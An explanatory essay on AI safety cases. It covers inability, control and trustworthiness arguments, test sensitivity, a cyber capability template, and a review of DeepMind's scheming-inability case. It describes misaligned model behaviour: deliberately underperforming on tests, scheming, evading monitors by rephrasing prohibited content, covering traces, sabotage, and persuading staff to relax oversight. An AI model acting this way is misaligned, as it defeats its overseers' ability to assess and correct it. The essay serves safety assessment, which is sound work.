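# Can safety cases guarantee AI safety? What method-based arguments, testing and formal proof can establish

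## What is a safety case, and what would count as a guarantee?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The people who build or run the system write it, usually before a big decision such as starting up a reactor or releasing an AI model. Somebody else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator, for example, then relies on it to decide whether to go ahead. Nuclear operators, railways and aerospace firms have used safety cases for years. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have tried to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

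In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case by its argument about an outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not a safety case on their own. A developer who says "We tested the system with the best available techniques" has described a process and must still argue that the risk is acceptable. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

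### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these parts by sketching a safety case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, it covers how people access the model and what safeguards surround it, including an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also includes a margin for improvement after release, such as a year of progress in prompting and supporting software. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Scope is especially difficult for general-purpose models, because users can bring them almost any task and no assessor can work through every scenario.

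The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to use a looser objective, perhaps a limit on what the model can do instead of a direct limit on risk.

Arguments break the objective into smaller claims which, if true, together imply that the developer has met it. Evidence consists of observable facts that support these claims, such as test reports, expert surveys, forecasts, mathematical proofs and records of company procedures.

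The sketch relies on an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm in question. One branch of such an argument, filled out for illustration, might look like this:

| Level | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top-level claim | Released in this way, the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. |
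| | Warrant | Experts have listed the capabilities that a model would need to cause such an event. A model with none of them cannot cause one, even if its users try. |
| 2 | Smaller claim | The model cannot guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. (Similar claims cover the other capabilities on the list.) |
| | Warrant | The test tasks are no harder than the real ones, and the testers did their best to draw out the model's full ability. |
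| 3 | Evidence | In the developer's tests and in those of an outside team, the model failed the tasks. |
| | Defeater | After release, somebody connects the model to software tools that let it do what it failed to do in the tests. |

A warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument. The defeater in the table undermines the step from "failed in the tests" to "cannot do it", even though the model really did fail the tasks. The developer might reply that the scope includes a margin for improvement, and the question would then be whether a year's margin is enough. The argument has a second gap near the top. A report of failed tasks does not yield a figure of one in ten million, so a real case would need much more to connect the capability tests with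 that number. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only to show the form, and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound.

The idea of a warrant comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue in courts and in ordinary life. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) applies it to a hospital system that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. A developer might tell a colleague that the system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The colleague may need nothing more. A doctor would want to know why that score bears on patient safety, and the answer is the warrant. A lack of staff training could be a defeater, since the claim may hold in a hospital with trained staff but fail in another that installs the same system without the training.

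Safety engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, commonly in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims appear as "goals", evidence as "solutions", and "strategies" show how a large goal divides into smaller ones. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three kinds of element. The two notations use "argument" differently, which causes some confusion. In GSN it means the whole hierarchy of claims, while in CAE it means the link between one claim and its support (the warrant). Leaving out the warrant is a substantive error. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a CAE diagram for an AI system in which the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The Office for Nuclear Regulation,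 which oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain, prescribes no notation. Its 2026 guide, *Safety cases*, advises inspectors to look for logical argument supported by evidence, however the operator presents it.

### From reactors to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Licences still require operators of British nuclear sites to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a review at least every ten years unless there is a strong justification for a longer gap.

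Elsewhere, safety mostly meant that manufacturers complied with detailed technical standards written by regulators. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in this approach. Kaas and Habli say it worked badly because firms ticked boxes without understanding their own risks, and because the rules lagged behind the technology or held it back. A safety case instead requires the firm to find the hazards in its own system and show that it controls them. The practice spread to petrochemical plants, railways, defence, cars and healthcare. The UK Ministry of Defence now requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires.

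Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, despite their long use, partly because such evidence is hard to gather when accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but critics say they create false confidence.

Safety cases spread quickly to frontier AI. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues and a separate group led by Joshua Clymer published the papers that most later work cites. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute also made safety cases a research programme. In *Safety Cases*, written for the institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that the approach can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

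Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. A nuclear safety case starts at the design stage and continues until decommissioning, and ONR expects it to address how hazards will be controlled before any risk from them exists. AI safety cases mostly argue that tests of a finished model found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the test flights did not crash. This criticism is fair for most of the published sketches, but less so for the idea itself. Buhl and colleagues also say that developers should begin the safety case during design and keep updating it after release, though they say little about how.

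### What "acceptably safe" means

In everyday speech, safety means freedom from harm. Complex systems rarely if ever achieve that, as Kaas and Habli observe, so engineers speak of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and that someone decides to accept. A system is "acceptably safe" when its residual risk is within the limit set by the people responsible.

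Setting the limit is a value judgement that evidence alone cannot settle. Kaas and Habli use the example of a lift. It is a matter of fact whether its cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires, but whether they ought to be a thousand times stronger is a value judgement. Somebody has to make that judgement before work on a safety case can start.

Part of the answer comes from British law, which requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer, such as the owner of a mine or reactor, weighs the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace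 safety, gives its staff two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

The word "grossly" tilts the scales towards safety, so a measure can cost more than its expected benefit and still be compulsory. No court has fixed how much more. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* cites a suggestion that John Locke, a former head of HSE, made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: a factor of about two where the risk to the public is low, and around ten where it is higher. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a new valve would lower the yearly probability of an accident from three in 10,000 to one in 10,000, that the accident would do £500 million of harm, and that the plant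 will run for another 20 years. Ignoring any discount for future years, the expected benefit is

0.0002 × £500 million × 20 = £2 million.

With a factor of ten, the operator would have to fit the valve unless it cost more than about £20 million. ONR accepts such calculations only in support of a reasoned argument. At the core of a demonstration, the operator must explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure does not count.

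ALARP is a duty, not a level of risk. ONR separately sorts risks into three regions (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable) to decide where to direct its attention. A tolerable risk is one that society lives with for some benefit while continuing to watch it and reduce it where possible. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats the regions as policy and ALARP as a legal duty that applies in all three. An operator can therefore do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk, or have a very small risk and still be in breach for skipping a reasonably practicable improvement. Buhl and colleagues, summarising practice in other industries, differ from ONR by applying ALARP only to the middle region.

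The ALARP rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI in practice. Inspectors usually judge ALARP by comparison with established good practice, and Buhl and colleagues think that best practice for frontier AI safety cases still has to be worked out. For new technologies, HSE advises following whatever good practice exists, then going back to first principles and comparing each further reduction in risk with its cost. That requires some estimate of the risk, which is hard to make for catastrophic harm from AI. Even a perfect ALARP demonstration would leave some danger, and HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur when an employer has done all the law requires.

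### Four meanings of "guarantee"

If the law itself allows for some harm, then a person who asks for a guarantee of safety needs to say what kind. For the hospital system that advises on ventilators, the request could mean any of the following:

- A proof that harm is impossible. No patient will ever suffer because of the system.
- A proof of one property under stated assumptions. The software never recommends taking a patient off the ventilator while the recorded oxygen level is below a set limit, provided that the sensor is accurate and the computer runs the program as the proof assumes.
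- A statistical bound at a stated confidence. For patients like those in the trial, fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, at 95% confidence. Analysts who calculate bounds in this way will get a false one at most 5% of the time, if their assumptions hold.
- A justified judgement that could be wrong. Given the trial results, the staff training and the checks around the system, this hospital has good reason to consider it safe enough to use.

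Safety cases traditionally offer a justified judgement, which Kaas and Habli call fallible knowledge. They adopt an account in which a person knows that a system is safe if their belief is true and comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as a competent reading of good test results. A reliable process can still go wrong, so a fully justified belief can be false. In a formal proof, by contrast, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true and the steps are valid. Safety arguments seldom have that form. They are written in ordinary language, they depend on facts about a particular ward and its staff, and a new fact can undermine them. Kaas and Habli consider this openness to revision an advantage, because reviewers should be able to challenge and reopen safety claims.

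They also argue that no AI safety case could do better in practice, even one that aimed at certainty. Developers cannot fully specify what they want a trained system to do, its inner workings are opaque even to its designers, and people use it in settings that no one listed beforehand. This seems right as an argument against a proof that harm is impossible. It is much weaker against a proof of a single narrow property, which leaves most of those uncertainties to its assumptions. Their account also depends heavily on the word "reliably". Nuclear engineers can cite decades of operating experience as evidence that the usual analyses catch the usual faults. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a developer also has to argue that the safety tests are a reliable source of true beliefs.

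Developers can build that argument from three kinds of material. In a method-based argument, they claim that a system is safe because they applied a chosen method and found no unacceptable danger. Inability arguments usually take this form, with tests of dangerous capabilities as the method.

Statistical assurance uses data from observed trials or past use to support a bound on a failure rate. The bound applies to future use only if that use resembles what analysts observed.

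Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property, called the specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system, and the proof applies to the real system only as far as that description is accurate.

One safety case may contain all three. The makers of the hospital system could prove the rule about oxygen levels, use a trial to bound the error rate, and report that a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm) found no danger without a safeguard. The safety case as a whole would still be a judgement that could be wrong, because someone has to argue that the rule, the error rate and the list of hazards together cover what can go wrong on the ward.

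## What follows when a chosen method finds no danger?

Suppose that the makers of the hospital ventilator system carry out a hazard analysis and find no danger without a safeguard. So far they have only described a search. To conclude anything about patients, they need an argument with three premises:

1. The team applied the method properly.
2. If the danger were present, the method would probably have revealed it.
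3. The method revealed no danger.

They conclude that the danger is probably absent.

Reviewers can check most of what they need about the first and last premises from records of who did the work, what procedure they followed and what they wrote down. The middle premise is harder to check because it concerns how the search would have gone if the danger had been real. It is a claim about the method's sensitivity, the probability that the method detects a danger that is present.

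If a guard correctly passes a working metal detector over a visitor and hears nothing, the guard has good reason to think that the visitor is not carrying a steel knife, but almost no reason to think that the visitor is not carrying a ceramic one. The search and its result are the same in both cases, and only the detector's sensitivity to the two materials differs. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that the detector is sensitive to the material in question.

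### Theories of why a method works

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical software, have built this concern into Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing and reviewing safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they argue that evidence must both support a claim and discriminate between the claim and its negation. In their example, an analyst tries to show that a system is reliable by reporting that it passed a certain number of random tests. An unreliable system would also pass that many tests eventually if nobody counted its failures. The report becomes useful only once it states that the passes were consecutive and that there were no other failures.

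Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also distinguish what testers measured from what the measurement means. They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour for the places without holes, because the count covered only aircraft that had survived. Aircraft with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the lower count did not mean that engines needed less armour than the fuselage.

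Somebody therefore has to explain why a given measurement supports a given conclusion. Repeating that explanation in every safety case would make the cases enormous, and the people who write them are seldom experts in every method they use. Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting the explanation in a separate document, which they call a theory, that safety cases can reuse as a warrant. A theory of an assurance method sets out how to perform the method, why it works, what can go wrong and which claims it can support.

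One of their examples is a measure of software testing called modified condition/decision coverage. Full coverage requires showing, among other things, that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. The measured claim is that the team ran tests based on the requirements and achieved full coverage, while the useful claim is that the program contains no unintended functions. A theory of this kind of testing connects the two. Roughly, if tests written from the requirements exercise all of the code, no code is left to do something nobody asked for.

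A theory also comes with conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call side-claims. In a simple theory of sound testing, a developer would have to show that:

- the testers had a sound way of telling right outcomes from wrong ones;
- they followed a sound procedure;
- they tested the same software that people will use.

The side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests needs its own evidence. The conditions can fail in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a team may have thoroughly checked its way of judging outcomes, but on the previous version of the software, and the requirements have since changed. Bloomfield and Rushby give that evidence no weight unless there is further information.

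Once experts have accepted a theory, reviewers need not examine it again in each new safety case. They only need to check that it suits the system and that the developer has met its conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that industry committees could standardise them for AI. That work is far from finished. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's case cited no external theory, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the theories it left unstated.

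### How much a clean result should change our minds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on sensitivity. Let *p* be the probability of danger before the test, *s* the sensitivity of the method, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when there is no danger. After a clean result,

P(danger | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

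The numerator is the probability that the danger is present and the method misses it. The denominator adds the probability that there is no danger and the method raises no false alarm, so it covers every way of getting a clean result.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a method never raises a false alarm. If its sensitivity is 80%, it catches 80 of the dangerous models and passes the other 20, along with the 900 safe ones. Of the 920 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or 2.2%. If its sensitivity is 40%, it passes 60 dangerous models, and 60 out of 960 is 6.3%. A developer could truthfully report in either case that they applied the method and found nothing, but the clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.2% in the first case and only to 6.3% in the second.

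The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, again without false alarms.

| Probability of danger before the test | After a clean result, 40% sensitivity | After a clean result, 80% sensitivity | After a clean result, 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 1.0% |

The bottom row shows that the three premises leave out the starting probability of danger. If danger was as likely as not to begin with, a fairly sensitive method that finds nothing still leaves a one-in-six chance of it. "Probably absent" therefore depends on the starting probability as well as on the method, and a developer who reports only the test leaves out half of what the calculation needs.

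A strict safety target would also require a very sensitive method. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe during its period of use. Suppose, pessimistically, that a dangerous model is certain to cause one. A developer who started with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, and had only one clean result, would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% to meet that target.

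The strength of a clean result can also be expressed as a ratio, which is how many times more likely a safe system is to produce it than a dangerous one. With no false alarms, the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*), which is 5 at 80% sensitivity and about 1.7 at 40%. Its logarithm is the "weight of evidence" that Alan Turing and I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for safety cases. A method with no sensitivity gives a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, however carefully the testers applied it. Running the same method again may add little, since whatever hid the danger the first time may hide it again. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to add evidence of a different kind.

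They suggest that reviewers use rough grades such as low, medium and high instead of exact numbers, and treat calculations like those above as "what if" exercises. That seems sensible for frontier AI, where the 10% starting probability is only an illustration and the sensitivity is usually unknown.

### Sensitivity to a danger nobody has seen

Researchers measure the sensitivity of a medical test by trying it on patients they already know are ill and counting how many it identifies. They can do this because the disease exists and they have another way to diagnose it. Nobody has a collection of AI models known to have caused, or to be capable of causing, the catastrophes that safety cases are about.

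Older industries partly address this problem by relying on a method's track record. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers judge a hazard analysis by the history of the method, the reasoning behind it and the diligence of the people who did it, not by the number of hazards it finds. But a missed danger enters the record only if it later causes harm or somebody finds it by other means. If the harm is rare, a poor method can keep a clean record for years. Developers of frontier AI lack a long record, so they have to rely on reasoning and diligence.

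Researchers can also plant a danger, for instance by training a model to hide a skill, and then ask testers who do not know about it to find it. If testers find 16 of 20 planted dangers, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with so few trials a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A clean result would then lower a 10% probability of danger to somewhere between 0.6% and 4.6%. This range reflects only the small number of trials. It also assumes that a natural danger would be as easy to find as a planted one, which nobody can check for a kind of danger that has never appeared. Planting dangers is still useful, because if a method misses them, there is little reason to think it would find subtler ones.

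### From a hacking contest to the real world

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most detailed published examples of a method-based argument. A developer could fill in the template to argue that a model is not capable enough to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. The argument runs from a broad claim down to test scores.

The top-level claim in this part of a larger safety case is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues define the limit of acceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet rigorously connect test results to a numerical limit. They then divide cyberattacks into novel attacks and conventional ones, which use techniques that security experts already observe and understand.

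For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In Goemans and colleagues' example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. At a minimum, the developer must examine the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

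Testers cannot let a novice attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are exercises they hope will predict real ability. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system. There are separate sets of challenges for finding weaknesses and for exploiting them. The developer compares the model's scores with thresholds that represent human attackers at different skill levels.

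The argument, read from the bottom up, moves from the test to the real world in five inferences. The table lists each inference with the condition it needs and a defeater, usually one that Goemans and colleagues list.

| Inference | Condition | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the threshold, so it cannot do the proxy tasks. | The testers drew out its full ability. | An attacker has better training data than the testers, or the model deliberately underperformed. |
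| It cannot do the tasks in the tested set-ups, so it cannot do them in the set-ups that attackers would use. | The set-ups cover both people who consult the model and software agents that run on it. | Attackers build a stronger agent than the testers did. |
| It cannot do the proxy tasks, so it cannot give a non-expert dangerous help in the real world. | The tasks and thresholds predict real performance. | Under commercial pressure, the testers chose tasks that the model does badly. |
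| It cannot help with the attacks on the list, so it adds no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks. | The list includes the easiest dangerous attacks. | Governments keep some methods of attack secret. |
| It adds no unacceptable conventional risk, so it adds no unacceptable cyber risk. | The developer will notice novel attacks after release and respond in time. | The harm comes too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. |

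Each row has its own version of the sensitivity premise. In the top row, the danger is a hidden ability, which testers would catch only if their efforts matched a real attacker's. Goemans and colleagues ask testers to keep improving the prompts, the supporting software and the fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) until further effort brings little gain. The developer can also set the threshold well below the dangerous level as a safety margin. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of that time were very unlikely to underperform on purpose. That judgement needs to be reassessed for each generation of models, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

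The weakest step in the argument seems to be the inference from proxy tasks to the real world. A contest puzzle has a known solution and a clear end point, while a real attacker may be stuck on one step and need help only with that. Experiments in which human volunteers use the model are closer to real conditions, but volunteers lack an attacker's motives and circumstances. Goemans and colleagues concede that a shortage of reliable data from such experiments makes an inability argument less credible.

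The bottom row involves almost no testing of the model. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. In this branch, Feakins and colleagues found evidence attached directly to a claim without an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expands the branch to show what a missing argument can hide. The expanded version includes evidence that the emergency procedure worked in a trial and a side-claim that the trial resembled real conditions. The defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. The procedure is also of little use if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

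Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims of completeness without supporting them. One is that weak testing effort and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. They say that the template "does not guarantee safety". It is useful because critics can see exactly where to object, which they can't do with a simple report of low scores. Combining the doubts from all five inferences into one level of confidence is a separate and difficult problem.

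### "Cannot", "could not get past the safeguards" and "would not"

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four ways to argue that a model is safe, and an inability argument is one of them. A test that finds no danger means something different in each.

An **inability argument** has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the model runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a **control argument**, the developer claims that monitoring or other restrictions prevent a catastrophe the model might otherwise cause. In a **trustworthiness argument**, the developer accepts that the model could cause great harm but claims that it won't, because it consistently behaves as intended. **Deference arguments** are for a future when AI systems are too complex for people to assess, and would rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved at least as reliable as human decision-makers.

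For control, the usual method is to have a red team (a group that plays the attacker) try to defeat the safeguards. If the red team fails, the result supports the safety case only to the extent that the red team is about as good at finding attacks as the model and its users, which becomes harder to claim as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which concerns AI systems that might manipulate people in pursuit of their own aims, argues that once a system is comparable to human experts, the red team's best attack no longer sets a believable upper limit on what the system could do.

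Trustworthiness arguments can also fail because a model may behave well in tests and badly in use, where conditions differ. Millions of users may together put far more effort into getting round its rules than the testers did. The model may also fail on very rare inputs, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans. If one input in a million triggers a disastrous response, testers who try 100,000 random inputs have only about a 10% chance of finding one, so their method has a sensitivity of about 10%. A billion uses after release would produce about a thousand disastrous responses. A record of good behaviour is also very weak evidence that a model isn't deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, since a model that was waiting would have the same record as a trustworthy one.

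Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* also predicts that inability and control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both need the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. If they are right, then as models become more capable of harm, developers will have to move towards arguments whose clean results are harder to interpret.

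### Is a clean test weaker than safe design?

Feakins and colleagues object to this whole style of argument. Their comparison with aircraft suggests that a test finding no danger at release is weaker evidence of safety than careful decisions throughout development. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept a case from a developer who tested the finished system but ignored the earlier decisions that shaped it.

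For AI, Feakins and colleagues would like evidence from every stage of a model's development and use. Before training, managers might weigh the risks of a new architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. During training, developers might filter out material about chemical or biological weapons. After release, developers would keep checking the model until they retired it.

The Bayesian calculation helps show what is right about this. Good design lowers the probability of danger before any testing. If careful development reduced it from 10% to 1%, even a poor test with 40% sensitivity would leave only a 0.6% probability of danger after a clean result. Without careful development, a test twice as sensitive would leave 2.2%. A safety case that includes design evidence also has an advantage over one with only test results when the sensitivity of the tests is unknown, as it usually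 is for frontier AI, because design evidence does not depend on the tests to reveal the danger.

One objection is that AI developers do not design their models the way engineers design an aircraft. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of building them in line by line. They train a large model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word or word fragment, then investigate what it can do. An aircraft engineer can explain in advance why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, but an AI developer can seldom say in advance how a change in training will affect every dangerous ability. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a similar doubt from within traditional safety engineering. They say that a safety case can only set out the reasons why a system is safe,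 and that systems based on machine learning may lack the structure and design that would supply such reasons.

Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They expect formal mathematical methods to struggle with large neural networks, and they accept that developers cannot completely remove weapons-related knowledge from a model because the training data are too vast. As an example of reducing risk during development, they cite a training technique that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported to cut the risk of scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. But the two organisations had to test trained models to get these figures. If the tests missed some kinds of scheming, the improvement could be smaller than it looks. Evidence about how a developer trained a model therefore depends more on testing than evidence about the design of a wing does.

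The reply convincingly explains why AI safety cases rely so heavily on tests, but it doesn't make the tests more sensitive. A developer who cannot offer good design evidence has a weaker safety case than one who can, whatever the reason. Since the burden of proof lies with the developer, they may sometimes have to delay or restrict the release.

The reply also applies mainly to the inside of the model. Developers still design everything around it, including which tools it can use, which data it can reach, who has access and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that engineers can place a component nobody can vouch for within an architecture where it needs little or no trust. This is safe design in the traditional sense, and it does not require understanding how the model works. But it returns the developer to a control argument, in which the evidence that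 the architecture holds will include a red team's failed attacks.

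## What did outside reviewers find in a published AI safety case?

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. They present the case as an inability argument, although it also depends on human oversight, as a control argument would. Six outside reviewers examined it for three months and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

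### DeepMind's argument

By the reviewers' account, DeepMind claims that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The claim covers "internal deployment", or use by the company's own staff. DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage, in which a model corrupts the company's code, research or decisions. The argument has two premises:

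1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

A stealthy model can act against its overseers' wishes without their noticing. A situationally aware model knows facts about language models and the setting it runs in, uses those facts to get things done, and looks for more such facts. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model is aligned, which would be harder.

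DeepMind sets its threshold for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model that gets at least as much oversight as an employee would need exceptional stealth to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites what it calls expert consensus.

The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to spot a chance for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. The others cover rule-breaking in a long strategic task, patterns of oversight, and attempts to steer a person towards a bad decision. In nine of the awareness tests, the model can finish its task only if it realises it must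 change a configuration file. In the other two, it has to repair a broken tool or find information in logs. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project, so the review took roughly four months of one person's time. They used Assurance 2.0, and one of its two creators, Robin Bloomfield, co-wrote the review. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team. The published review contains no reply from the company.

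The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope, logic and evidence, and independently worked out how a model used inside Google could cause harm. Throughout, they tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy.

A hostile reading is a useful check, but its fairness depends on what the case was for, and the reviewers couldn't tell. DeepMind cites the case in the model card, its published summary of the model, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. However, DeepMind later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision anyway. That seems too strict for some of their findings, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, which few people would expect in a research paper. It is fairer for gaps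 in the argument itself, which would be flaws in a research paper too.

The reviewers also credit DeepMind's case with being "unusually explicit" about its structure and possible defeaters, and they attribute its shortcomings more to the state of the field than to the company.

### An unclear claim about an unclear system

DeepMind never defines "severe harm" in the safety case, which was the reviewers' first difficulty. In a separate paper, it describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and leaves society to decide which incidents between a single self-driving car crash, which doesn't qualify, and the permanent destruction of humanity, which does, are severe. The reviewers needed a more exact definition, so they drew on New York's RAISE Act, which concerns AI safety, and on a British government scale for security risks. They counted an incident as severe if it caused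 losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind's top-level claim is also broader than its argument. The claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but most of the text concerns harm through scheming. DeepMind writes in the abstract that such a model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing the harm, but in the argument diagram it writes that the model "could not" cause it.

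The reviewers found no description of the system in the safety case. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, supporting software and safeguards. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, including the person who sets the task and the staff who approve the result. In their view, DeepMind's tests cover only the language model.

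Other components of the system may supply abilities that the model lacks. If the supporting software puts details of the company's network into the prompt, the model doesn't have to discover them. If the software divides a harmful plan into small steps that each look harmless, a monitor that checks one step at a time may never raise an alarm. The whole system could then behave as though it were aware and stealthy, even if the model alone is not.

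The deployment setting was just as vague. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people rely on. DeepMind does not specify which teams would use the model, what they could use it for or who would check its work.

Finally, DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. The reviewers point out that during those months the company would be trying to improve some of the abilities the case depends on the model lacking. An agent that understands its situation is more useful to customers, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires also help with honest work. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the case.

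### Gaps in the logic

DeepMind argues that the model lacks stealth or situational awareness, but not necessarily both. Assurance guidance discourages arguments of this form. The reviewers consider it risky here because a model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, and a stealthy model without that awareness might find everything it needs to know in its prompt. If either ability is dangerous alone, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

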